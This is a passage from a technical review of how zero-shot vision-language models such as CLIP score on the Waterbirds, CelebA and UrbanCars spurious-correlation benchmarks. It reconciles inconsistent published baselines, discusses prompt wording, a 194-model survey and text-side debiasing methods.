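| Benchmark and classifier | Worst group | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, zero-shot | 59.38 | 91.97 | 32.59 |
| Waterbirds, standard training | 70.71 | 98.75 | 28.04 |
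| CelebA, zero-shot | 77.69 | 81.11 | 3.42 |
| CelebA, standard training | 54.84 | 94.96 | 40.12 |

Their abstract states that zero-shot models do no better than standard training when the problem is a spurious correlation. This is true on Waterbirds, where zero-shot worst-group accuracy is 11 points lower than with standard training, but not on CelebA, where it is 23 points higher. The comparison also depends on the encoder. In Zhang and Ré's results, the pattern is the same with ViT-L/14, but with ResNet-50 the zero-shot classifier beats the probe on both benchmarks.

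Researchers usually blame a trained classifier's gap on correlations in its training data. Setlur and colleagues argue that because zero-shot models have similar gaps, their pretraining data probably contain "analogous spurious correlations". Their theorem shows how such a correlation could lower the score, but it assumes the correlation exists. The analogy holds only if the gaps are similar. They are similar on Waterbirds, at 33 and 28 points, though either reliance or offset can produce a gap of the same size. On CelebA the gaps are 3 and 40 points, so the argument fails on one of the two image benchmarks it was meant to cover.

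The small CelebA gap doesn't prove that gender has no effect. CLIP's average accuracy of 81.1% is below the 86.7% that a classifier would get by always answering "not blond". Suppose the average counts each test image once. Blond people make up 13.3% of the images, and CLIP gets at least 77.7% of them right, so they account for at most 3.0 of the 18.9 percentage points of error. At least 15.9 points come from people without blond hair whom CLIP calls blond. CLIP therefore answers "blond" for at least 26% of the images, about twice the true share.

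Seo and Han's trained networks had the opposite offset, towards "not blond". A zero-shot classifier without that offset would have a much smaller gap even if it used gender just as much. The arithmetic limits the effect of gender among people without blond hair. Accuracy on the men and on the women must lie between 77.7% and 86.8%, so the two can differ by at most about nine points. The arithmetic doesn't limit the effect as tightly for blond people.

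*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) left CelebA out of its results because CLIP's accuracy did not drop for blond men. It did find that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet's baby pacifier class fell by 69.1% when there was no baby in the picture. CLIP can thus have a large gap on one attribute and none on another, so each supposed pretraining correlation needs its own evidence.

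Setlur and colleagues describe CelebA with gender as the label and hair colour as the spurious attribute, the reverse of the usual task. This is probably a slip, because their numbers fit the usual task better. They report that CLIP predicts the "confounder" with 99.2% average accuracy, which is plausible for gender but much too high for hair colour, where other papers report averages between 72% and 88%. They list their prompts for Waterbirds but not for CelebA, so readers can't use the prompts to check.

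### Several scores for one checkpoint

Two papers that use the same checkpoint (saved model weights), prompts and test images should report the same zero-shot score. The next table lists Waterbirds baselines from four papers. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are smaller transformers with patches 32 and 16 pixels wide.

| Encoder | Source | Waterbird prompt | Worst group | Average | Group weights in the average |
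|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | Zhang and Ré | best of several | 25.7 | 87.3 | not stated, probably training split |
| ViT-L/14 | *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* | "a photo of a waterbird" | 31.9 | 83.7 | not stated, probably test split |
| ViT-L/14 | *SegDebias* | "A photo of a waterbird" | 45.3 | 84.4 | test split |
| ViT-L/14 | Setlur and colleagues | "This is the image of a waterbird." | 59.4 | 92.0 | not stated, but not equal |
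| ViT-B/32 | Zhang and Ré | best of several | 47.0 | 88.8 | not stated, probably training split |
| ViT-B/32 | *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* | "a photo of a waterbird" | 41.4 | 68.5 | not stated, probably test split |
| ViT-B/32 | *SegDebias* | "A photo of a waterbird" | 41.5 | 69.1 | test split |
| ViT-B/16 | Zhang and Ré | best of several | 34.0 | 88.1 | not stated, probably training split |
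| ViT-B/16 | *SegDebias* | "A photo of a waterbird" | 25.8 | 79.8 | test split |
| ResNet-50 | Zhang and Ré | best of several | 36.6 | 92.2 | not stated, probably training split |
| ResNet-50 | *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* | "a photo of a waterbird" | 35.4 | 80.6 | not stated, probably test split |

The averages for ViT-B/32 are 20 points apart, at 88.8% and 68.5%, although the worst-group scores differ by less than six. A likely explanation is that the averages use different group weights. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 86.3% of landbirds on land, 41.4% of landbirds on water, 75% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. Its average is 68.5% with the test split's weights and 86.4% with the training split's.

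Zhang and Ré also seem to have used training weights for their ResNet-50 average. With test weights, the classifier could average 92.2% with a worst group of 36.6% only if it got about 99% of the images in the other groups right. Setlur and colleagues can't have used equal weights, because a classifier with 59.4% on one group and 100% on the other three would average only 89.8%, which is below the average they report.

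Prompt wording explains some of the rest, and it varies even among papers that call their baseline plain zero-shot classification. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) uses "This is a picture of a landbird." *SAGE* (2025) uses "an image of landbird", which it takes from *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (2023). *Density-Aware Translation* reports baselines with different prompts, because it ran its own CLIP baselines with "a photo of a landbird" but copied its ALIGN and AltCLIP baselines from *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*. The test images can also differ, since *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* rebuilt Waterbirds for its experiments and kept the name.

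*SegDebias* and *Density-Aware Translation* report worst-group accuracies of 45.3% and 31.9% for ViT-L/14, a difference of about 86 photographs out of 642. Neither the weights nor the printed prompts explain the gap. The prompts are the same apart from a capital letter, and the two papers' worst-group scores for ViT-B/32 agree to within a fraction of a point. *SegDebias* may have taken its ViT-L/14 baseline from earlier work with a different set-up. Image preprocessing or an unreported change of prompt could also be responsible.

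It is even harder to tell which model produced the 59.4% reported by Setlur and colleagues. They call the encoder L/14 in one passage and L/16 in another, and they cite both OpenAI's paper and DataComp, a later project that trained its own CLIP models, for the CLIP family. Their score may therefore come from a different checkpoint. Even without it, the scores for ViT-L/14 range from 25.7% to 45.3%.

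On CelebA the papers also differ in how they name the second class.

| Encoder | Source | Classes as named | Worst group | Average | Type of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | Zhang and Ré | blond, not blond | 62.1 | 71.9 | not stated |
| ViT-L/14 | *SegDebias* | "celebrity with blond hair", "… dark hair" | 72.8 | 87.6 | all test images |
| ViT-L/14 | *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* | "celebrity with blonde hair", "… dark hair" | 73.4 | 81.2 | not stated |
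| ViT-L/14 | Setlur and colleagues | not given | 77.7 | 81.1 | not stated |
| ViT-B/32 | *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* | "celebrity with blonde hair", "… dark hair" | 78.9 | 84.3 | not stated |
| ResNet-50 | Zhang and Ré | blond, not blond | 74.0 | 81.9 | not stated |
| ResNet-50 | *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* | "celebrity with blonde hair", "… dark hair" | 69.7 | 81.6 | not stated |

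The benchmark's "not blond" label includes grey, red and light brown hair. A prompt about dark hair describes many of these people badly, which may be one reason CLIP predicts "blond" so often. The printed prompts in *SegDebias* and *Density-Aware Translation* differ only in the spelling of "blond", so this mismatch can't explain why their average accuracies differ by 6.4 points, or nearly 1,300 photographs, while their worst-group accuracies are only half a point apart.

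*SegDebias* also misidentifies the largest group. It attributes the lower averages of debiasing methods on CelebA to blond women, who it says make up 49% of the test set. According to the published counts, blond women make up 12% of the images, and women without blond hair make up 49%. The difference matters when explaining the average because CLIP's most common mistake on CelebA is classifying people without blond hair as blond.

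Comparing encoders by worst-group accuracy can mislead, even where two papers agree. Zhang and Ré's worst-group scores on Waterbirds fall from 47.0% with ViT-B/32 to 34.0% with ViT-B/16 and 25.7% with ViT-L/14. Setlur and colleagues also found that the gap on Waterbirds did not shrink with scale. A reader might conclude from these results, perhaps wrongly, that bigger models or models with finer patches rely more on the background.

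The averages in *SegDebias* suggest another possibility. Combined with the test-split weights, they imply that ViT-B/32 gets at most 77% of landbirds right and ViT-B/16 at least 84%. So ViT-B/16, which has the lower worst-group score, is better on landbirds, and its worst group must be one of the two waterbird groups. A threshold that favours "landbird" more would have this effect with no change in background reliance. Most papers don't report the four group accuracies that could distinguish the two explanations.

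### A survey of 194 models

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) removed most of these differences in procedure by scoring 194 public models themselves. The models come from 16 families, have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, and were pretrained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion images. Sarridis and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars, but did not include Waterbirds.

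UrbanCars resembles Waterbirds but has two spurious attributes. Each image combines a car, a background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The label is whether the car is an urban or a country type, and the background and the second object can each match it or not, giving eight groups. Sarridis and colleagues used names of car types in the prompts (compact, sports and sedan against truck, jeep and pickup) to avoid the words "urban" and "country", which could also describe the scene. A model may still associate "jeep" with country roads. For CelebA they also used several phrases per class, including red, grey and auburn hair for people who are not blond.

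They then ranked the models by size, by amount of pretraining data and by score, and calculated Spearman correlations. A Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of pretraining data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
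| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

CelebA scores follow general accuracy quite closely, so the differences between models on CelebA may come in large part from how well they recognise hair colour. UrbanCars scores correlate weakly with general accuracy and hardly at all with model size. The correlation with size depends somewhat on the prompts, and was 0.19 with the 80 templates normally used for ImageNet. The models are related to one another, and newer ones often combine a larger network with better data, so these correlations can't isolate the effect of any one choice.

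Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differ only in the size of the image network. They found 11 sets of models that share a family, pretraining data, resolution and patch size, and compared every pair of sizes within each set, 26 pairs in all. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA it was worse in 16 pairs, with an average change of −0.6 points. On UrbanCars it was better in 12 pairs and worse in 13, with an average change of −4.2 points.

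The average drop on UrbanCars comes entirely from the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models, which were pretrained on Google's WebLI dataset. These models make up nine of the 26 pairs, and in those pairs the larger model scored about 15 points lower on average. In the other 17 pairs, the larger model scored about 1.5 points higher. These results give little support to a general rule that larger models rely more on context.

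Individual results vary far more than the averages. The four sets below show the scores as the network gets larger.

| Training recipe | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP 2 data, 378 pixels | 82.3, 83.0 | 84.4, 86.0 | 76.8, 31.2 |
| MetaCLIP 2 data, 224 pixels | 73.1, 79.9 | 83.0, 86.1 | 46.1, 52.0 |
| SigLIP 2 on WebLI, 256 pixels | 79.3, 82.3, 84.5 | 86.7, 85.5, 85.9 | 82.4, 34.4, 50.4 |
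| CLIP on LAION-2B, 224 pixels | 75.2, 77.9, 77.5, 80.1 | 83.3, 84.4, 78.9, 87.6 | 72.8, 48.8, 70.0, 78.4 |

With the MetaCLIP 2 data at 378 pixels, the larger network scored 45.6 points lower than the smaller one on UrbanCars, but slightly higher on ImageNet and CelebA. Both networks were trained on the same dataset, so a difference in how often cars and country backgrounds occurred together can't explain the drop. Of the corresponding networks at 224 pixels, the larger scored six points higher.

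Patch size has similar effects. OpenAI trained ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 on the same 400 million image-text pairs, but ViT-B/16 scored 51.2% on UrbanCars and ViT-B/32, which has larger patches, scored 29.6%. Across seven such comparisons, larger patches lowered the UrbanCars score by an average of 6.8 points and raised the CelebA score by an average of 1.6.

Changes in a model's threshold could help explain these swings. A drop in worst-group accuracy from 76.8% to 31.2% corresponds to a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations in that group's margins, which a change in class offset could produce as easily as a greater reliance on the scene.

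Sarridis and colleagues also measured how accuracy correlates with model size and data size. The correlation with model size was 0.52 when both the background and the second object matched the car, and 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The correlations with data size were 0.53 and 0.54, respectively. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models get better at exploiting context. This is better evidence of reliance on context than the worst-group scores, because it compares matching images with conflicting ones. But the correlations are across a mixed collection of models, and they don't estimate how many of any one model's answers would change if the background changed.

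### Pretraining data and the 25-point gap

Based on the data correlations, Sarridis and colleagues stress the quality of pretraining data as well as its amount. Their main example compares two datasets of similar size. Models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group, while models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap of about 25 points to curation alone.

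Other rows of their own results don't support so strong a conclusion.

| Pretraining data | Curated or filtered | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | yes | 78.4 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| DFN-2B | yes | 79.9 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | yes | 77.4 | 84.2 | 49.7 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | no | 75.0 | 77.7 | 54.1 |
| DataComp-1B | yes | 77.3 | 81.1 | 62.0 |
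| CommonPool-1B | no | 54.0 | 52.7 | 62.0 |

The three curated datasets of 2 to 2.5 billion images average from 49.7% to 78.7% on UrbanCars, and one of them does worse than the unfiltered CommonCrawl. Unlike the rest, DFNDR-2B also uses "dataset reinforcement", which gives a model extra training signals from other models, and it was introduced together with the MobileCLIP2 model family. Data, training method and architecture therefore all change in the 25-point comparison.

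DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B make a closer pair. DataComp was filtered from a pool of web images using CLIP's scores for how well each image matched its caption, while CommonPool consists of unfiltered images from such pools. Models trained on the filtered data scored 23 points higher on ImageNet and 28 points higher on the worst CelebA group. On UrbanCars, both sets of models averaged 62.0%. The architectures behind the two averages may differ, so this isn't a controlled experiment either. Still, if filtering alone made models much less dependent on backgrounds and nearby objects, one would expect some improvement on UrbanCars.

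Sarridis and colleagues compared datasets in seven sets, with model family, resolution and patch size held fixed, and report that larger and curated datasets tended to do better. This makes the data reasonable to consider when choosing a model, but it doesn't show which properties of the data matter. Curation can change how well captions match images, the mix of subjects, the quality of the photographs, and how often an object appears in a particular setting, such as a jeep in the countryside. None of the dataset averages is reported with a count of such pairings.

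Generative models such as GPT-4o-mini write an answer instead of comparing embeddings, so the trends among these 194 models may not hold for them.

### Do the benchmarks agree?

If CelebA and UrbanCars both measure how much a model depends on spurious attributes, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Bell and colleagues made such agreement one of three tests that a benchmark for spurious correlations should pass. They applied the tests to eight established benchmarks, using networks trained on each with 22 methods.

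The first test is whether standard training leaves large differences in accuracy between groups. The standard deviation across groups was 12.7 points on Waterbirds and 23.6 on CelebA, but only 0.7 on ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet pictures for studying the effect of backgrounds. ImageNetBG has no real worst group and fails the test. The second test is whether different training methods get different worst-group scores. The standard deviation across methods was 5.3 points on Waterbirds, 13.9 on CelebA and 2.2 on ImageNetBG.

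The third test, convergent validity, is whether benchmarks that measure similar things rank methods similarly. Bell and colleagues judge similarity by $K$, the log ratio that compares a reweighted model with a standard one on the worst test group. They designed $K$ to reflect how strongly attribute and label go together, how easy the attribute is to learn and how easy the label is to learn. A measure of correlation in the data would capture only the first. A benchmark passes if its ranking agrees most with those of benchmarks that have a similar $K$. Waterbirds and CelebA both do fairly well on this test, though their rankings agree only mildly. The rankings on Waterbirds and NICO++ are nearly opposite, and the best method on Waterbirds is the second worst on NICO++.

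The first two tests are easy to apply to zero-shot models, since one can measure how much a CLIP model's accuracy varies between groups and whether different CLIP models get different scores. The third test does not apply, because both models used to compute $K$ learn from the benchmark's training split. The high $K$ of Waterbirds therefore gives no information about what CLIP learned from the web.

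The rankings from the 194-model survey are a partial substitute. They agree somewhat across benchmarks, but only six models are in the top 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars, compared with about two if the rankings were unrelated. Family averages also differ between the benchmarks. MobileCLIP2 ranks first on UrbanCars with 80.1% and seventh on CelebA with 78.8%, while SigLIP ranks first on CelebA with 87.0% but averages 67.9% on UrbanCars.

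This weak agreement is evidence against treating either score as a measure of general robustness to spurious correlations. A model's CelebA score is a poor guide to how it will handle backgrounds. But the weak agreement doesn't show that either benchmark is invalid, since a model could use backgrounds to classify cars and ignore gender when it classifies hair. Bell and colleagues expect benchmarks to agree only when they pose a similar problem, and without a zero-shot version of $K$, nobody can say how similar these two are.

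Such a survey is still useful for choosing a model. Under the same procedure, a SigLIP model with 384-pixel images scored 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars, while a MetaCLIP 2 model scored 86.0% and 31.2%. The SigLIP model is the safer choice for similar images and prompts, whatever the reason for the difference. The two models differ in architecture, training objective, size and data, and even the matched sets change either the network or a whole dataset at once, so the survey can't show whether a correlation between words and backgrounds caused a difference in score.

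## Experiments that change the prompt

A zero-shot classifier gets its final layer from two short phrases, whereas a trained network learns that layer from labelled images. A researcher can therefore change the zero-shot score by rewording the phrases, without changing the images or the image encoder.

The margin model makes this precise. Suppose the average image embedding in a group is $\mu+y\,p+a\,q$, where $\mu$ is the mean over the four groups, $p$ is the shift due to the bird and $q$ is the shift due to the background. Let $t=v_{\mathrm{water}}-v_{\mathrm{land}}$ be the difference between the two prompt embeddings. The average margin in the group is then

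$$\mu\cdot t+y\,(p\cdot t)+a\,(q\cdot t).$$

Up to a common scale, the class offset is $\mu\cdot t$, the pull of the bird is $p\cdot t$ and the pull of the background is $q\cdot t$. The image encoder determines $\mu$, $p$ and $q$, and the prompts determine $t$. Attribute reliance therefore depends on both the model and the pair of prompts, and rewording the prompts can change the offset and both pulls at once.

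### Class names and label definitions

CLIP's text encoder splits rare words into pieces, so it probably processes "waterbird" as "water" and "bird". A prompt with "water" in it should resemble pictures of water whatever birds are in them, so a model might favour "waterbird" for any lake scene, even if its pretraining data had shown ducks in forests as often as on lakes. This would be attribute reliance but not a shortcut, because it would come from the class name rather than from a correlation between birds and backgrounds.

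The word "landbird" is rare in ordinary captions, which are more likely to mention a sparrow or a woodpecker. The class is also broad. The species lists in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, which follow Sagawa and colleagues, contain 43 waterbirds and 157 landbirds, and the landbirds include five kingfishers and two waterthrushes. The benchmark counts it as an error to call a belted kingfisher a waterbird, though many people would give the same answer.

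CelebA's second class is everyone who is not blond. Captions seldom mention what a picture lacks, so a model may embed a "not blond" prompt close to the "blond" one. "Dark hair" avoids the negation but covers only part of the class. Sarridis and colleagues used a longer list that also includes "brunette" and "bald". With those prompts, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored 75.8% on its worst CelebA group and ViT-B/16 scored 72.2%. *PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) used "dark hair" and reported 75.8% for ViT-B/32 and 62.0% for ViT-B/16. The longer list may have helped ViT-B/16 but not ViT-B/32, though the two papers may also have used different images.

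*Species196* (2023), a species-recognition dataset, tests class names more directly. Common names gave higher zero-shot accuracy than scientific names or machine-written descriptions of the same species.

### Species names instead of "waterbird" and "landbird"

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* tested two CLIP models on Waterbirds with prompts that name species, such as the mallard or the western grebe. Both models were still less accurate when the background did not match the bird, so at least part of the background effect in these models does not depend on the word "water".

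Species names may still raise the score a lot. In that test, OpenAI's CLIP classified 70.1% of its worst group correctly, while other papers report 25.8% and 34.0% for ViT-B/16, probably the same encoder, with the word "waterbird" in the prompt. An improvement is plausible because An and colleagues found that ViT-B/16 identifies the exact species out of 200 in 56.1% of the CUB photographs, and confusing one gull with another doesn't lower the score when there are only two classes. But the test with species names departed from the usual zero-shot procedure in other ways, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the names. Its results also "vary substantially" with the prompts, according to the paper that reports them. A cleaner test would keep the usual whole-image procedure and change only the names.

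### Mentioning the attribute in the prompt

Setlur and colleagues compared prompts that name only the label with two variants that also mention the spurious attribute. One adds an instruction to ignore the attribute, and the other describes the label and attribute together, as in "This is the image of a waterbird in front of forest." They also tested prompts for the attribute alone.

| Prompt | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
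|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 59.38 | 91.97 | 77.69 | 81.11 |
| Label, ignore the attribute | 61.37 | 92.58 | 86.73 | 90.28 |
| Label and attribute | 57.38 | 88.15 | 78.54 | 83.11 |
| Attribute alone | 90.55 | 96.33 | 95.01 | 99.15 |

Setlur and colleagues state that the instruction "did not substantively impact worst-group performance". That fits Waterbirds, where the score rose by 2.0 points, but not CelebA, where it rose by 9.0. They also tested language models on two text benchmarks, and the instruction lowered the score by 6.4 points on the one about toxic comments. They may have meant the average change over all four tasks, which is only 1.5 points.

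They also report a change of less than 1% when the prompt describes label and attribute together. The change was 0.85 points on CelebA, but 2.0 on Waterbirds and 5.0 on the toxic comments. With these prompts, the model predicts label and attribute jointly. If an answer counted as correct only when both were right, accuracy on the label alone may have been higher than the table suggests.

CLIP's text encoder turns "ignore gender" into part of an embedding rather than following it as an instruction. If the phrase added the same vector to both class prompts, that vector would cancel out of $t$ and no answer would change. The phrase can therefore have an effect only by changing how the encoder represents the rest of the sentence. Setlur and colleagues don't give the wording they used for images, so readers can't check which words had the effect.

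The CelebA results suggest that the phrase reduced a class offset. Worst-group accuracy under the plain prompt was 77.69%, which no whole number of correct answers can give for the 180 blond men or the 2,480 blond women in the official test split. If Setlur and colleagues used that split, the worst group consisted of people without blond hair. Average accuracy rose by 9.2 points. If the average counts each image once, at least 6.2 of those points came from people without blond hair whom CLIP had called blond. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 3.4 to 3.6 points. A prompt that corrected a lean towards "blond" would produce this pattern even if CLIP used gender as much as before.

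The same arithmetic identifies the worst group on Waterbirds. An accuracy of 59.38% equals 1,339 of 2,255 landbirds and matches no whole number out of 642 waterbirds. The high average implies that these were the landbirds on water. In *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, the worst-group score of 31.93% for ViT-L/14 equals 205 of 642, so the worst group was a waterbird group. Both papers describe a plain zero-shot test of an L/14 encoder, but their lowest accuracies are in opposite classes. The prompts differ ("This is the image of a waterbird." and "a photo of a waterbird"), and the checkpoints may differ too.

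### Context prompts

PerceptionCLIP, the method of An and colleagues, puts the context into the prompt and then compares the classes within that context. It first embeds a prompt for every combination of class $y$ and context $z$, such as "a photo of a waterbird, on land". From the similarities it estimates how probable each context is for the image $x$. It then estimates the class probabilities within each context and averages them:

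$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,\hat p(z\mid x).$$

Mentioning land in both prompts is meant to stop a land background from favouring "landbird". As with the instruction to ignore gender, the context words would cancel out if they added the same vector to both prompts. Any gain therefore depends on how the text encoder combines them with the class name.

An and colleagues report the worst-group accuracies below. They don't say which images they used, but all their Waterbirds scores fit the group sizes of the training split, and several are impossible on the test split. For example, 16.07% is 9 of the 56 images in one training group. The scores, group sizes and reported averages together determine which group is worst in each cell and the number of correct answers.

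| Encoder | Class only | With land or water | With more backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.1 (waterbirds on land, 9 of 56) | 16.1 (waterbirds on land, 9 of 56) | 35.7 (waterbirds on land, 20 of 56) |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.3 (landbirds on water, 87 of 184) | 66.1 (waterbirds on land, 37 of 56) | 60.3 (landbirds on water, 111 of 184) |
| ViT-B/16 | 26.8 (waterbirds on land, 15 of 56) | 16.1 (waterbirds on land, 9 of 56) | 41.1 (waterbirds on land, 23 of 56) |
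| ViT-L/14 | 44.6 (waterbirds on land, 25 of 56) | 44.9 (waterbirds on water, 475 of 1,057) | 61.1 (waterbirds on water, 646 of 1,057) |

A zero-shot model can fairly be tested on training images, but using them makes the scores very noisy. ViT-B/16's fall from 26.8% to 16.1% reflects a difference of six photographs out of 56, and one standard error on 56 images is between five and seven percentage points.

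For ViT-L/14, adding "on land" or "on water" to the prompts barely changed worst-group accuracy, from 44.6% to 44.9%, but the new prompts seem to have replaced a background problem with an offset problem. The worst group changed from waterbirds on land to waterbirds on water, where the background matches the bird. CLIP was therefore at least as accurate on waterbirds in front of land as on waterbirds in front of water, so the expected background effect on waterbirds had disappeared. CLIP instead leaned strongly towards "landbird", since it got at most 68 of the other 3,738 images wrong.

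On CelebA, adding gender to the prompts raised the score by 6.6 points for ResNet-50, 0.9 for ViT-B/32 and 3.1 for ViT-B/16, but lowered it by 3.1 for ViT-L/14. The ViT-L/14 score rose above its original 77.4% only when An and colleagues also added age (79.1%) and race (80.8%). The benchmark treats gender as the spurious attribute, not age or race, so that gain is weak evidence that CLIP had been relying on gender.

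Extra text can also raise accuracy even when it contains no information. In a separate test on altered ImageNet pictures, An and colleagues added a description of the alteration to the prompt, and accuracy rose by 1.16 points on average. Adding a random string of characters raised it by 0.64 points.

The wording of the context also matters. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) added keywords to CLIP's prompts and found that well-chosen ones such as "ocean" raised both average and worst-group accuracy. Plain group names helped less, and poorly chosen keywords lowered worst-group accuracy. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* tested PerceptionCLIP on ViT-B/32 with two ways of describing the background. Worst-group accuracy was 23.4% with the bare label and 59.8% with "A photo with a spurious feature," in front of it.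 People are unlikely to write such a caption, and the 36-point difference is hard to attribute to how well the image encoder represents birds.

### Choosing a template for each image

*SAGE* keeps the class words and changes only the template around them, separately for each image. It starts from a fixed set of 80 templates. For each one, it fills in the class names, embeds the prompts and computes the image's similarity to every class. The template's separation score for that image is the highest similarity minus the lowest. With $u$ for the image embedding and $v_i^j$ for the embedding of class $i$ in template $j$,

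$$\sigma_j=\max_i\,u\cdot v_i^j-\min_i\,u\cdot v_i^j.$$

SAGE then classifies the image with the template that has the largest $\sigma_j$. With two classes, $\sigma_j$ is the absolute value of the margin, so SAGE uses the template whose margin is farthest from zero.

The paper argues that a biased template brings the two class probabilities close together, so a wide separation should mean little bias. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's theorem, in which bias creates a wide separation by making the wrong class much more probable than the right one. A template with a large class offset would also separate the probabilities widely on most images. The empirical support is better, since templates with higher separation scores had higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA in all five models tested. The paper does not report this correlation for Waterbirds.

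The next table gives worst-group accuracy with the encoders unchanged. ALIGN and AltCLIP are other models of CLIP's type.

| Model and benchmark | Plain prompt | Average of 80 templates | Random template | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 41.0 | 48.4 | 45.8 | 41.3 |
| ViT-B/32, Waterbirds | 27.5 | 23.5 | 34.2 | 46.0 |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 27.6 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 47.8 |
| ALIGN, Waterbirds | 50.0 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
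| AltCLIP, Waterbirds | 37.2 | 29.6 | 34.1 | 42.6 |
| Mean of five, Waterbirds | 36.7 | 36.2 | 40.1 | 44.9 |
| Mean of five, CelebA | 75.3 | 73.2 | 74.9 | 80.6 |

For ViT-L/14, the choice of template alone can change worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 20 points. Part of the mean gain on Waterbirds has little to do with SAGE's selection rule, since a random template scores 3.4 points higher than the plain prompt. On CelebA, a random template is no better than the plain prompt, so the 5.3-point gain can be attributed to the selection rule.

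### Removing the attribute from the text embedding

Another group of methods edits the prompt embeddings directly. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) removes the directions that correspond to the attribute and then applies a calibration step, without any training or images. In the simplest case, a researcher embeds a prompt for a water background and one for a land background, takes the unit vector $d$ along their difference, and replaces each class embedding $v$ with

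$$v'=v-(v\cdot d)\,d.$$

The new $t$ has no component along $d$. The pull of the background falls to zero if $d$ points the same way as $q$, the shift that a background causes in the image embedding.

*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* compares this projection with two other text-side methods. "Group prompts" describe class and attribute together. "Ideal words", from *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, treats a prompt's embedding as a class vector plus an attribute vector, and classifies with the class vectors. The table gives worst-group accuracies but leaves out PerceptionCLIP, whose Waterbirds scores in the paper's comparison again fit counts of training images.

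| Benchmark and method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, plain prompt | 41.4 | 31.9 | 35.4 |
| Waterbirds, group prompts | 43.5 | 10.4 | 49.8 |
| Waterbirds, ideal words | 60.3 | 64.2 | 39.9 |
| Waterbirds, projection | 55.0 | 58.9 | 60.8 |
| CelebA, plain prompt | 78.9 | 73.4 | 69.7 |
| CelebA, group prompts | 74.9 | 68.9 | 70.6 |
| CelebA, ideal words | 78.1 | 76.7 | 65.7 |
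| CelebA, projection | 77.9 | 77.7 | 69.1 |

Removing the background direction raised the Waterbirds scores by 14 to 27 points, while removing the gender direction changed the CelebA scores by −1.0, +4.3 and −0.6 points. This is some evidence that background associations in the prompts matter on Waterbirds and that gender associations matter much less on CelebA. The evidence would be stronger with a control that removes an unrelated direction of similar size, because any change to $t$ can also change the class offset.

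A background direction taken from text may also match the images poorly. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) tried several sources for the direction to remove on Waterbirds. With a vision transformer, worst-group accuracy was 17.5% when the direction came from general text about land or a body of water, and 46.6% when the text named a specific scene, such as a forest or a lake. When the direction came from random photographs instead, accuracy was 54.8% for the general backgrounds and 57.9% for the specific ones. A text-side correction may therefore fail because of the background prompt, so its failure is weak evidence that the classifier ignores the background.

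### Do prompts change rankings or only levels?

Prompt sensitivity would matter less for research if new wording raised or lowered the accuracy of all models together. The best evidence that it does comes from Sarridis and colleagues, who repeated their survey of 194 models on CelebA and UrbanCars with the 80 templates normally used for ImageNet. The trends stayed largely the same. The correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy went from 0.48 to 0.49 on CelebA and from 0.05 to 0.19 on UrbanCars. The correlation between the amount of pretraining data and worst-group accuracy went from 0.57 to 0.52 on CelebA and from 0.41 to 0.49 on UrbanCars.

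This check supports the survey's conclusions about size and data, but it doesn't compare the rankings directly. Two rankings that correlate at 0.48 and 0.49 with model size could correlate with each other at anything from about −0.5 to 1. Sarridis and colleagues have the scores to calculate the correlation between the rankings but don't report it. The check also leaves out Waterbirds, and the templates vary only the words around the class name.

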